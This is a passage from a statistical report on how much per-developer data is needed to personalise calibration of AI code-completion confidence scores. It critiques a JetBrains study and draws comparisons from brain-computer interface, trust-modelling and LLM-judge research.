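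Recent behaviour is hard to interpret as a personal trait. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, found that a developer's acceptance rate in the current session was the strongest predictor of their next decision. A high rate could mean that the developer is generally receptive, that today's task suits the assistant, or that the developer is in the mood for help. They used one model for everybody, and only nine people used the tool regularly, too few to separate these explanations.

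The acceptance rate in their study rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after they introduced a filter that blocked 35% of requests. If developers' willingness to accept suggestions had stayed the same, the filter could have raised the rate to at most about 28%, by blocking only suggestions they would have rejected. Something else must also have changed between the two periods, such as the tasks or the developers' experience with the tool.

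An engineer can separate differences between developers from differences between projects by fitting a model with one set of deviations for each, then comparing the two variances. The useful evidence comes from developers who work on several projects and from projects with several developers. If Ana's rate stays low on every project, the difference is probably due to her, but if it rises to match her new colleagues' rates when she moves, the project is the better explanation. If every developer has worked on only one project, the only evidence of a project effect is that colleagues have similar rates, which could be due to either a demanding project or a team of demanding people.

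## What happened when calibration was personalised for real developers?

The most direct evidence on personal calibration maps comes from JetBrains, which makes code editors. Koohestani and colleagues tested a population map on the company's logs, then adapted it to each developer. The adapted maps had lower calibration error and a slightly positive skill score. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from treating developers differently, or how many suggestions were needed from each developer.

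### A population map trained on masked code

The logs cover 24,767,961 suggestions on 759,983 devices between 1 January and 1 July 2025, an average of about 33 per device. Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model, generated all the suggestions, which were in Java, Python or Kotlin. Each suggestion appeared on screen at least once before the developer accepted or dismissed it.

The researchers scored how closely each suggestion matched the developer's final code, from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as an acceptance. Partial acceptances made up only 0.059% of the data, so the choice of cut-off hardly matters. Developers accepted 26% of suggestions overall (28% in Java, 24% in Python and 23% in Kotlin).

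The population map did not come from these logs. The researchers fitted it to about 20,000 examples in which Mellum filled in a masked piece of existing code. It therefore learned how well Mellum reproduces missing code, not how often developers accept its suggestions. They fitted separate maps for the three languages in the same way, then applied all the maps to the logs. Each cell below gives the ECE, followed by the Brier skill score against the average acceptance rate:

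| Suggestions | Raw confidence | Population map | Language's own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.300, −0.524 | 0.082, −0.006 | 0.100, −0.022 |
| Python | 0.298, −0.567 | 0.096, −0.018 | 0.083, −0.005 |
| Kotlin | 0.317, −0.694 | 0.112, −0.059 | 0.116, −0.065 |
| All | 0.301, −0.558 | 0.092, −0.015 | – |

The population map removed more than two-thirds of the expected calibration error (ECE), but its forecasts were still slightly worse than predicting 26% every time. In the preprint's abstract, Koohestani and colleagues conclude that the map does not, on average, make confidence more reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in ECE. In their abstract for the FSE 2026 software engineering conference, they say instead that it does not consistently make confidence more useful as a reliability signal, which fits the results better.

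A separate map for each language helped in Python but did slightly worse in Java and Kotlin. These maps were also trained on masked code, so the result is weak evidence about whether developers' acceptances need a different map in each language.

### Maps that adapt to each developer

For the personal maps, the researchers replayed each developer's log in order:

1. Start from an existing map, such as the population map.
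2. Use the current map to predict the outcomes of the next block of suggestions.
3. Score those predictions against what the developer did.
4. Retrain the map on the developer's recent suggestions, then move on to the next block.

Each prediction uses only earlier outcomes, so the test does not reward a map for memorising the answers. One version kept a single map per developer. Another kept a separate map for each project that a developer worked on. The researchers also divided the users, and the user-project pairs, into three groups by activity:

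| Map | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population map | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| Per user, overall | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| Per user, low activity | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.009 |
| Per user, average activity | 0.066 | 0.169 | 0.016 |
| Per user, high activity | 0.065 | 0.164 | 0.024 |
| Per user and project, overall | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Per user and project, low activity | 0.095 | 0.179 | −0.040 |
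| Per user and project, average activity | 0.072 | 0.169 | 0.003 |
| Per user and project, high activity | 0.065 | 0.163 | 0.012 |

Even the least active users had positive skill with a personal calibration map. Splitting each user's log by project brought no overall benefit and made results worse where the log was short. The researchers attribute this to a lack of data. A hierarchical model could reduce the harm by shrinking each project's map towards the user's overall map.

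Koohestani and colleagues propose leaving suggestions uncalibrated at first, then switching each user to a personal map once there is enough data. They would keep project maps for people who are very active in one project. In their own results, raw confidence had a skill score of −0.558, which is a reason not to start uncalibrated. Elsewhere in the preprint they recommend the population map when data are scarce, which makes more sense. Switching at a fixed point has the same weakness as the insurers' all-or-nothing rule, and they don't say how much data is enough.

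### How developers want to see reliability

In the same study, three professional designers held 90-minute sessions to sketch ideas for how an editor should display a calibrated probability, and five developers then discussed the ideas in interviews. The developers wanted to know why a piece of code might be unreliable, and found a score alone too little to act on. All five also wanted to set their own thresholds.

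The researchers made two mock-ups based on these ideas. One put a yellow signal beside an autocompletion, with a tooltip that prompted the developer to review it. The other highlighted medium-reliability lines in yellow when the assistant generated code from a written request. In a survey of 153 professional developers, both designs received median ratings of 3 out of 5 for usefulness and for effect on trust, and 2 out of 5 for disruption. When asked to choose, 76 preferred the highlighted lines, 55 preferred the autocompletion signal and 17 rejected both.

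The survey could not test the clear preference for colours over numbers that the preprint reports, because both mock-ups used colour. The evidence for that preference comes from the designers and the five interviews. The preference for highlighted lines is also uncertain. If the 131 people who chose a design had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 76 to 55 would occur about 8% of the time.

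Colours would also hide most of what the personal maps learned. For a developer who accepts 26% of suggestions, a well-calibrated map with a skill score of 0.02 against that rate would give forecasts mostly within about 6 percentage points of it, between 20% and 32%. An editor with three colour bands would probably show nearly all of them in the same colour.

### The skill scores use different references

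The population map's skill score of −0.015 and the personal maps' score of 0.020 are measured against different baselines, so the difference of 0.035 is not the skill that personalisation added. The population map's score measures improvement over a fixed acceptance rate. The personal maps' score measures improvement over a forecast that starts at the average rate and then adapts to the outcomes in each block. If that forecast adapts to each user separately, it is itself a personal acceptance rate, and perhaps a partially pooled one.

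The personal maps had a Brier score of 0.166 and a skill of 0.020, which implies that the adapting reference scored about 0.169, compared with 0.192 for the fixed rate. So the adapting reference also achieves most of the drop from 0.195 to 0.166, and the personal maps beat it by only about 0.003.

Two things could explain why the reference improved. The first is that the population row averages over suggestions, while the personal rows average over users. If the typical user accepts only 21.5% of suggestions, a constant forecast of that rate would score 0.169 without any personalisation. The second is that users' acceptance rates may differ enough for an adapting forecast to be much better than a fixed one.

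These figures put a rough upper limit on τ, the spread of users' true rates. Users' Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.054. A beta distribution of acceptance rates with a mean of 24% and a τ of about 12 percentage points would produce both that spread and the reference score of 0.169. Some of the spread must be sampling noise, so τ is probably smaller, which puts k above about 13. This is compatible with the tighter limit from the Copilot logs, which put k at 25 or more.

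Whether 0.020 is a good result depends on how well the reference adapts. If the reference is a well-tuned shrunken rate, 0.020 is what the confidence score adds beyond the developer's acceptance rate, and the total benefit of personalisation is larger. If the reference adapts too slowly, part of the 0.020 is due to the weak reference. For example, with τ = 0.10, a shrunken rate that ignores the confidence score has a skill of 0.027 after 20 suggestions against a reference fixed at 26%. The preprint does not state how much weight the initial 26% carries.

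Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe the same problem in weather forecasting. Their example, much like that of Ana and Ben, has two islands where nobody can predict the weather. If the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, forecasting those rates every day gives a skill score of 0.46 compared with always forecasting the pooled rate of 50%. They recommend calculating skill within each group before averaging, and checking that forecasting each group's usual rate scores zero.

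Averaging skill over users, as Koohestani and colleagues do, avoids the island problem, but Hamill and Juras warn that skill scores from small groups are unstable. Skill scores are also very sensitive to unusual acceptance rates. If a map's forecasts are 8 points too high, the error lowers skill by 0.03 for a developer who accepts 26% of suggestions, but by 0.33 for one who accepts 2%. A few developers with such low rates could account for much of the −0.040 for low-activity pairs. Averaging differences in Brier score would give them less weight.

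### ECE is harder to compare

The fall in ECE from 0.092 to 0.066 also mixes two kinds of average. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual binned estimate is too high, by an amount that can differ between models, and more so with little data or many bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

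Sampling noise adds almost nothing to the population map's ECE of 0.092, because there are nearly 25 million suggestions, but it could account for much of the personal maps' 0.066. A perfectly calibrated map would still have an average ECE of 0.066 if each test contained 28 suggestions in one bin, or about 140 spread evenly over five bins. The preprint does not give the size of its blocks, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.066 is real error.

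The population map's figure has the opposite problem. Its ECE is pooled across users, so it misses errors that cancel out between them, as Ana's and Ben's do. If it were scored user by user, the population map's ECE would probably be above 0.092, so the like-for-like improvement may be larger than the published one.

### A better population map might capture much of the gain

Some of the improvement must come from correcting mistakes that the population map made for nearly everyone, because that map had never been trained on developers' acceptances and every personal map was retrained on them.

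The published figures give a minimum size for those mistakes. An ECE of 0.092 means that forecasts and outcomes differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points across bins, so the average squared gap is at least 0.092², or about 0.0085. Shifting every forecast in a bin by that bin's gap would lower the Brier score by exactly the average squared gap, from 0.195 to about 0.187 or less. This corrected map would have a skill score of at least 0.029 against the fixed 26% forecast, without using the users' identities.

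That 0.029 is not directly comparable with the personal maps' 0.020 because the references differ, but it shows that the confidence score has some skill for predicting acceptance, which the original population map lost. Refitting that map once on everybody's acceptances would recover much of this skill without needing extra data from individual users. Without a test of the personal maps against a refitted population map, the study cannot show that developers needed different maps.

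### Active users are not the same people with more data

Skill rose from 0.009 in the low-activity group to 0.024 in the high-activity group, which Koohestani and colleagues take as evidence that personal maps improve with data. The preprint doesn't report the activity cut-offs or the number of users in each group, so we can't use the trend to work out how many suggestions per user personalisation needs.

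The groups also contain different people. Frequent users may do work that suits the assistant or have steadier habits, either of which could make their choices easier to predict from the first day. A frequent user's score also averages over the whole log, including the early blocks when the map had little data.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 0.009 and 0.024. The ± figures beside the skill scores, such as 0.020 ± 0.107, are standard deviations across users, not margins of error. With more than about 400 users in each group, chance would not usually produce a difference this large, and the logs probably contain far more users than that. The standard deviations also suggest that results vary widely between users. If skill were normally distributed, about 43% of users would have a negative score, although some of the variation must be noise from short logs.

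The overall averages for user-project pairs are also inconsistent with the group results. Overall skill is 0.013, but the highest skill in any of the three activity groups is 0.012, and a weighted average cannot be higher than all its parts. Rounding could explain the difference only if nearly every pair were in the high-activity group, and then the overall ECE would be close to that group's 0.065 instead of 0.068. The overall row and the group rows must therefore use different sets of pairs or different weights.

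### A filter had probably removed some suggestions

The logs contain only suggestions that developers saw, and JetBrains was already hiding suggestions it expected them to reject. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a small model that runs on the developer's machine and filters suggestions before they appear. Its inputs include the surrounding code, typing speed and Mellum's token scores. In tests, it raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%. By March 2025, it was filtering Mellum's suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin.

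Koohestani and colleagues do not discuss this filter, but it was probably active for at least part of their six months. If it removed many low-confidence suggestions, the remaining scores would cover a narrower range and be less useful for predicting acceptance. That could help explain the low skill scores, and it would also make personal slopes harder to learn. In the earlier illustration, halving the variance of the scores would double the slope's k from 231 to 462 suggestions.

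A map fitted to these logs may be wrong for suggestions the filter hides, because the logs contain no outcomes for them. Newer logs are probably even more selective. JetBrains Research (2026) reports that another model now skips about a third of completion requests before Mellum generates anything, because developers are unlikely to accept the result.

### An experiment that would locate the crossover

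JetBrains could settle most of these questions with the logs it already has. It would fit the calibration maps on different amounts of each user's history, while keeping the users and test suggestions the same.

For each user with at least 550 suggestions, the researchers would set aside 50 consecutive suggestions as a test block. They would fit that user's maps to the n suggestions immediately before the block, with n set to 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The test block would stay the same for every n, so changes in the score could not be due to the user's habits or the difficulty of the work. The researchers would take the population map, the average acceptance rate and the variances between users from other users' earlier logs.

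The experiment needs several forecasts, because each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Original population map and one refitted on acceptances | The cost of training on masked code |
| Refitted population map and separate personal map | The crossover for maps without pooling |
| Refitted population map and partially pooled map | The value of personalising the map |
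| Partially pooled map and warm-started map | The value of choosing the amount of pooling explicitly |
| Partially pooled map and shrunken acceptance rate | What the confidence score adds to a personal rate |

Koohestani and colleagues used the warm-started map, which continues training from the population map. The separate map needs a rule for users whose short logs contain only acceptances or only dismissals, because the ordinary fit has no finite solution for them. The researchers should choose that rule before looking at the results, because it could move the crossover.

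The main measure would be the difference in Brier score between two forecasts on the same test block, averaged within each user and then across users. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models because it cancels out the difficulty that both forecasts face. It also shows that treating related observations as independent can make margins of error up to three times too small. Here, each user's 50 test suggestions are related, so each user should count as one unit. With τ = 0.10 and n = 20, treating every suggestion as independent would make the margin of error for a shrunken rate's advantage about 1.7 times too small.

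A bootstrap can give an interval for the crossover. The researchers would draw users at random with replacement, recalculate the average scores at every n, and record where the two curves cross. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the crossover depends on which users were sampled. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related observations in this way.

### How many users the experiment needs

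Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the sample size for a paired comparison as

N = (2.80 × SD/δ)²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences, here across users. The 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size with a 5% false-positive rate.

The average difference is zero at the crossover, so no sample can detect it there. The practical aim is to show that the separate estimate is worse at half the crossover and better at twice the crossover. For acceptance rates in the populations from earlier, with 50 test suggestions per user, the normal model gives these requirements:

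| τ | Crossover | Users needed at half the crossover | Users needed at twice the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 suggestions | about 110 | about 150 |
| 0.05 | 76 suggestions | about 220 | about 360 |
| 0.03 | 213 suggestions | about 480 | about 880 |

Whole maps will need more users than a rate, because they can go wrong in more ways. The JetBrains results give a rough value for SD: users' skill scores had a standard deviation of 0.107, or about 0.018 in Brier score. Detecting an average difference of 0.001 would then take about 2,600 users. Testing seven log lengths makes a false positive more likely. The Bonferroni correction for this divides the 5% error rate by seven, which raises the requirement to about 4,100 users.

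Detecting the same difference by comparing different people at each log length would take far more users, about 46,000 in each of two groups, because users' Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.054. Kotawala warns that several common sample-size calculators can give half the correct number when researchers adapt them for paired data. It is safer to run a pilot with a few hundred users and calculate the standard deviation from their paired differences.

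The JetBrains logs contain enough suggestions for at most 45,000 devices to have supplied 550 each. The experiment needs about a tenth of that number, but all of its users would be unusually active. A second sample could include people with only 70 suggestions, using up to the first 20 to fit the maps and the next 50 to test them. If the results at 5, 10 and 20 suggestions differ between the two samples, the heavy users' crossover would be a poor guide to when a newcomer's map should change.

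## How much data per person has personalisation needed in other settings?

Brain-computer interface researchers have run an experiment similar to the one proposed for JetBrains. These devices let a person control a computer by imagining a movement, such as closing the left or right hand, while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity. People's signals differ, and collecting recordings from a new user is slow, so researchers have a practical reason to ask when a personal model becomes worthwhile.

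### A crossover between five and ten recordings

De and Gupta (2026), in *Cross-Subject Priors for Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Latent Structure Influence Models*, compared three models of these signals on the same 70 people: a separate model for each person, a population model fitted to everybody else, and a partially pooled model. The partially pooled model adds λ imaginary recordings with average properties to the person's own, so λ is the strength of the prior. De and Gupta chose λ = 1 using 35 other people and then kept it fixed.

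The table shows how well each model predicted new recordings from the same person, measured by average log-likelihood per tenth of a second. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Recordings per hand | Separate | Population | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.484 | −5.412 | −5.402 |
| 10 | −5.385 | −5.412 | −5.366 |
| 15 to 20 | −5.352 | −5.412 | −5.347 |

The separate model overtook the population model somewhere between five and ten recordings per hand. The partially pooled model had the best average for every number of recordings tested. Its lead over the better of the other two was largest at ten recordings, close to the crossover, as we would expect from the algebra for acceptance rates.

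With five recordings, however, the population model made better predictions for 50 of the 70 people. Partial pooling was still better on average because the population model's predictions were very poor for a few unusual people. With ten recordings, each model was better for 35 people, and with 15 to 20, the partially pooled model was better for 51.

What the estimates were shrunk toward also mattered. De and Gupta also tried a prior of the same form with generic values instead of the population's. With five recordings, this generic prior did worse than the population prior for 69 of the 70 people.

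In the simple theory, the best prior strength for an acceptance rate equals the crossover and stays the same as the log grows. In a later exploratory analysis, however, De and Gupta found that the best λ was 4 with five recordings and 1 with 15 to 20, both below the crossover. This may be because a single λ applied to about 30 parameters, and people may differ much more in some than in others.

The answer also depends on the measure. The same people's data gave a crossover below ten recordings on one measure, but none when the task was to tell which hand a person was imagining. On that task, the population model was right 60.6% of the time, while neither personal model exceeded 57.2% with any number of recordings tested. Raising λ improved accuracy to the population model's level, but no further. De and Gupta think the difference between left and right is much the same in everyone and hard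 to learn from 20 recordings of one person.

In a second dataset, with nine people and different equipment, the population model came from elsewhere. On its own, it was worse than separate models fitted to as few as five recordings. But with five recordings, using it as a prior improved predictions for all nine people, and it did about as well as a prior learned from the other eight people in the dataset. This supports the earlier suggestion that a small team could borrow its prior from a larger group.

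### Larger models need more recordings

Jayaram, Alamgir and colleagues (2015), in *Transfer Learning in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gave their decoders up to 200 recordings from a new person. Each of the ten people in the study took a turn as the new person, while the other nine supplied the prior. Each recording had 1,536 features, from 128 electrodes and 12 frequency bands.

The better decoder used one weight per electrode and one per band, or 140 weights. With partial pooling, it matched the pooled decoders when the newcomer had supplied little data, and it had the highest average accuracy at 200 recordings. A separate decoder of the same form needed all 200 to match it. The pooled decoders were trained on the newcomer's recordings as well as everyone else's, which made them harder to beat than a fixed population model.

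Partial pooling worked less well when the decoder had a weight for every feature, starting out worse than the corresponding pooled decoder. Jayaram and colleagues attribute this to having only 300 recordings per person for more than a thousand weights. Nine people is also a very small sample for learning how so many weights vary together. A two-parameter calibration map should be much less vulnerable to these problems.

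Neither study measured calibration. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (Davis, 2026), however, used the Brier score on 20 datasets with 8 to 109 people each, but compared only population models. Averaging over many plausible sets of parameters, instead of using the single best set, did not significantly change the Brier score. Davis proposes partial pooling as the next step.

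### What the federated-learning theorem leaves out

Chen and colleagues compare the error rates of one global model and of separate models for each client, and prove that one or the other will be near-optimal. Suppose each of many clients has n observations, with N in total, and R is the typical distance between a client's best parameters and the average. The global model's extra error is then of order 1/N + R², and that of separate models is of order 1/n.

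The constant factors that the theorem ignores can matter. With ten recordings in De and Gupta's study, the two simple models differed by 0.027, and partial pooling beat the better one by 0.019.

Chen and colleagues also analyse FedProx, a method that penalises each client's model for moving away from a shared one, much as a partially pooled map does. They prove that its extra error, averaged over clients, is at most of order R/√n + 1/N when clients are similar. Because R/√n is then larger than R², this guarantee is weaker than the one for the plain global model. The weaker guarantee is not an argument against partial pooling, because it is only an upper limit and the shrunken acceptance rate beats both simple methods on average at every n.

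The theorem also assumes that clients have similar amounts of data. Users of a coding assistant have different amounts, so making the same choice between a global model and separate models for all of them would be wrong for many.

### Predicting how far people trust a drone

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predicted a person's trust rating instead of their signals or decisions. Thirty-nine people each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, with help from drones that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable at detecting threats. After each trial, they rated their trust on a continuous scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to values from 0 to 1.

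The model describes trust with a beta distribution, so predicted trust is α/(α + β). α rises by a fixed amount each time the drones are right, and β rises by its own fixed amount each time they are wrong. Each person has four parameters, which are the starting values of α and β and the two step sizes. Guo and Yang estimated these for 38 people, used the results as a prior for the remaining person, and updated that person's parameters after each new rating.

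For example, suppose a person starts with α = 60 and β = 40, and each success adds 20 to α while each failure adds 50 to β. Predicted trust starts at 60%. One success raises it to 67%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. Later, when α is 600 and β is 400, a success raises it only to 61% and a failure lowers it only to 57%. With drones that are right 80% of the time, this person's predicted trust eventually settles at about 62%.

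Guo and Yang varied both the number of ratings at the start and the gap between later ones:

| Ratings at the start | Later ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every 10 trials | 0.076 |
| 10 | Every 10 trials | 0.072 |
| 20 | Every 10 trials | 0.071 |
| 40 | Every 10 trials | 0.068 |
| 10 | Every 2 trials | 0.059 |
| 10 | Every 5 trials | 0.064 |
| 10 | Every 25 trials | 0.085 |

Collecting eight times as many ratings at the start reduced the error by only about a tenth. Spreading ratings over the session helped more. With 40 ratings at the start and one every ten trials, about 45 in total, the error was 0.068. With 10 at the start and one every two trials, about 55 in total, it was 0.059. The extra ratings probably explain little of that difference. Recent ratings are more useful because trust changes during the session.

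These results do not show how many ratings personalisation needs. Guo and Yang compared their model with two older trust models, which had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but not with a version of their own model that used the average four numbers for everyone. The small improvement after five ratings could mean that five are enough to learn about a person, or equally that the model's accuracy came mostly from the prior and the drones' record.

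A trust rating also contains much more information than an accepted or dismissed suggestion. If a rating is typically within about 7 points of the person's underlying trust, its noise variance is about 0.005. A yes-or-no decision by a developer who keeps 26% of suggestions has a variance of 0.19. By that measure, one rating gives as much information as nearly 40 decisions, so five ratings are not comparable to five decisions.

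Another approach is to personalise before there are any ratings. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) divided 130 people into three types: those whose trust follows the beta model, those whose trust swings widely, and those who hardly trust the system. Seven traits from a survey, including neuroticism and expectations of the technology, predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy. The accuracy would probably be lower for new people, because the researchers chose those traits for differing between the types among the same 130 people. It also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest type, which equals that type's share of the group.

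### Correcting an automated judge

Companies increasingly use a language model as a judge to score the answers of other AI systems. If the judge is too harsh or too lenient, they can correct its scores by fitting a map from them to a sample of trusted ratings. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a linear map, which has an intercept and a slope like Platt scaling, with a neural network that can learn almost any smooth curve. The trusted ratings came from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the judge by distorting those ratings, partly in a way that no linear map can undo.

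| Labelled examples | Map | Average error | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Linear | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| 100 | Flexible | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| 1,500 | Linear | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| 1,500 | Flexible | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The last column measures how far the distribution of corrected scores is from the distribution of trusted ratings. Without correction, the average error was 0.738.

The evidence is thin for Morandi's recommendation to use the linear map when labels are scarce. Even with 100 labels, the flexible map had the lower average error. The linear map matched the distribution better in the single random draw of the data that Morandi tested. Over 50 draws, however, the linear map's average mismatch with 100 labels was 0.060, about the same as the flexible map's 0.058 in that single draw.

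Across the 50 draws, the two-parameter map improved little after the first 100 labels. Its average error was 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500. In theory, estimating two parameters from n examples raises the expected squared error by about 2/n of the noise variance. With 100 labels, that adds about 2% to the squared error and 1% to the typical error, which is close to what Morandi found.

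A developer's separate calibration map would have the same 2% penalty after 100 suggestions, but the penalty would matter far more than it does for the judge, whose raw scores explain about 80% of the variation in the trusted ratings. If a calibrated confidence score has a skill of only 0.03 for predicting acceptance, as the JetBrains figures suggest, a 2% penalty would cancel about two-thirds of that skill.

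Morandi also describes a hierarchical version that shares information between rubrics (sets of scoring criteria), but the experiment used only one rubric, so it did not test pooling.

### Fine-tuning on one developer's code

The closest setting to a coding assistant is code completion, where researchers have personalised the model instead of its confidence. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) fine-tuned models (continued their training on a narrower set of examples) for 136 developers at two open-source organisations, Apache and Spring. They measured how often each model exactly reproduced the developer's code on that person's 500 most recent examples.

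Each of the 136 developers had between 1,000 and 46,600 training examples. Training a small model of 60 million parameters on a developer's own code improved the results for 106 of them, but the gain was statistically significant for only 41 (30%). Training on the whole organisation's earlier code, about 18,000 to 908,000 examples, gave significant gains for 64% of developers and was the best option for 118.

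For the ten most active developers at each organisation, the researchers separated the amount of data from its relevance. These are the averages over the 20 developers:

| Extra training data | Number of examples | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8% |
| Unrelated projects | 146,000 to 888,000 | 28.9% |
| Organisation, cut to the developer's amount | 10,000 to 47,000 | 29.1% |
| Developer's own code | 10,000 to 47,000 | 30.8% |
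| Whole organisation | 146,000 to 888,000 | 33.2% |

With equal amounts of data, the developer's own code was more useful than the organisation's. But the organisation had so much more code that the model trained on it performed better overall. The gain from training on a developer's own code also varied widely, with three of the 20 developers accounting for about three-quarters of the total. Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the largest gains to repetitive, project-specific code.

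The advantage of the larger dataset was smaller with Code Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on a developer's own code raised exact matches by 2.8 points on average, and training on the organisation's code raised them by 3.8. Both models are far weaker than current assistants. The study also did not try training on the organisation's code first and then on the developer's.

These data volumes are a poor guide to how much data calibration needs. Fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters and changes which code the assistant suggests, while fitting a calibration map adjusts two numbers and does not change the suggestions. Fine-tuning also learns from code the developer has written, which may exist before they first open the assistant, whereas a calibration map needs their responses to suggestions. Because a fine-tuned model produces different suggestions with different confidence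 scores, an engineer who fine-tunes a model for one developer would have to check that developer's calibration map again, and some of the developer's earlier logged responses might no longer apply.

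## How much information does each logged suggestion carry?

The calculations so far mostly assume that each logged suggestion is an independent observation of a developer whose habits stay the same. In real logs, suggestions from the same afternoon resemble one another, old ones go out of date, and some outcomes are missing. The number to compare with k is therefore the effective sample size, the number of independent, up-to-date suggestions that would give an equally accurate estimate.

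### Suggestions from one session resemble one another

If Ana spends an hour on code that the assistant handles badly, she may dismiss 30 suggestions in a row. Those dismissals are alike mostly because they come from the same hour's work. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. Here, it is the share of the variance in one developer's decisions that comes from differences between sessions. For a developer who keeps 26% of suggestions overall, a ρ of 0.05 means the underlying rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

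If every session contains m suggestions, the resemblance multiplies the noise variance of the developer's average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

The effective sample size is the number of logged suggestions divided by the design effect. The Copilot logs that Mozannar and colleagues studied contain about 316 suggestions per programmer, in sessions of about 36. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.7, so the 316 suggestions are equivalent to about 116 independent ones. The JetBrains logs that Koohestani and colleagues studied contain about 33 suggestions per device, in sessions of about six, which are equivalent to about 26 independent ones at the same ρ. The average Copilot user therefore supplied almost ten times as many suggestions as the average JetBrains device, but only about 4.5 times as much information.

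Neither study reports ρ, so 0.05 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, and the answer depends heavily on the value:

| ρ | Copilot, 316 suggestions | JetBrains, 33 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 235 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 116 | 26 |
| 0.10 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 16 |

A single session carries at most as much information as 1/ρ independent suggestions, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. At that ρ, 20 suggestions from one session carry as much information as about 10 independent ones, while four from each of five sessions carry as much as about 17. A product team that waits for a fixed number of suggestions before personalising would do better to require several sessions as well.

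Unequal sessions reduce the information further. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends correcting for this once the standard deviation of group sizes exceeds 23% of their mean. Coding sessions probably vary far more than that, since the Copilot sessions lasted 21 minutes on average but the median was only 12. The protocol of a stroke study, *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, gives the formula

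design effect = 1 + ρ·((cv² + 1)·m − 1)

where cv is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. With a cv of 1, the Copilot figure falls from 116 to about 70. Giving less weight to each suggestion in a long session recovers part of the loss, raising the figure to about 93 if session sizes follow an exponential distribution.

These averages also don't show how much users differ. If a tenth of JetBrains devices supplied 70% of the suggestions, the other nine-tenths would average only 11 each. A typical user's log may therefore be much shorter than the mean.

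Ignoring the resemblance between suggestions makes an engineer trust personal data too much. With τ = 0.05 and k = 76, the average Copilot user's own record should get a weight of 60%, but treating all 316 suggestions as independent gives it 81%. Ignoring the resemblance also inflates the estimate of τ. If all Copilot users had the same true rate of 26%, subtracting the noise expected from 316 independent suggestions would still leave an apparent τ of about 3 points.

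Correlation within sessions affects the slope of a calibration map less than the intercept. A good or bad session moves all of its outcomes together, which mainly affects the intercept. The slope depends on comparing high-scoring with low-scoring suggestions, and these comparisons lose almost no information if scores vary as much within sessions as across the whole log.

The most direct remedy is to add a deviation for each session to the hierarchical model, alongside the one for each user. Dividing each user's log-likelihood by the design effect before adding the penalty takes less computation. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, develops a more general method, which multiplies each group's contribution by its own factor, chosen so that the model's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Sugasawa also shrinks the factors,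 because those for small groups are unreliable.

### Old suggestions go out of date

Users change as they gain experience, and the clearest evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands in response to a written request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The share of turns (a request and the work that follows it) in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Some of this is probably selection, because these users had signed up only since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was using the tool several times a day.

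The tasks people use coding tools for also change over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

A common response is a forgetting factor, λ. Each new suggestion multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by λ, so a suggestion's influence fades gradually. The effective sample size of weighted data is

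(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

As the log grows, this approaches (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), so the log never counts for more than 199 suggestions with λ = 0.99, or 39 with λ = 0.95. Koohestani and colleagues' personal maps have a similar limit, because they retrain each map only on the user's recent suggestions.

A state-space model chooses the rate of forgetting from an assumption about how fast people change. It treats the developer's true rate as a hidden quantity that moves slightly between suggestions, and re-estimates it after each outcome. Suppose a developer's distance from the population mean tends to halve over 500 suggestions, which is about three weeks of use for the average person in the Copilot study. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, again for a population that keeps 26% of suggestions:

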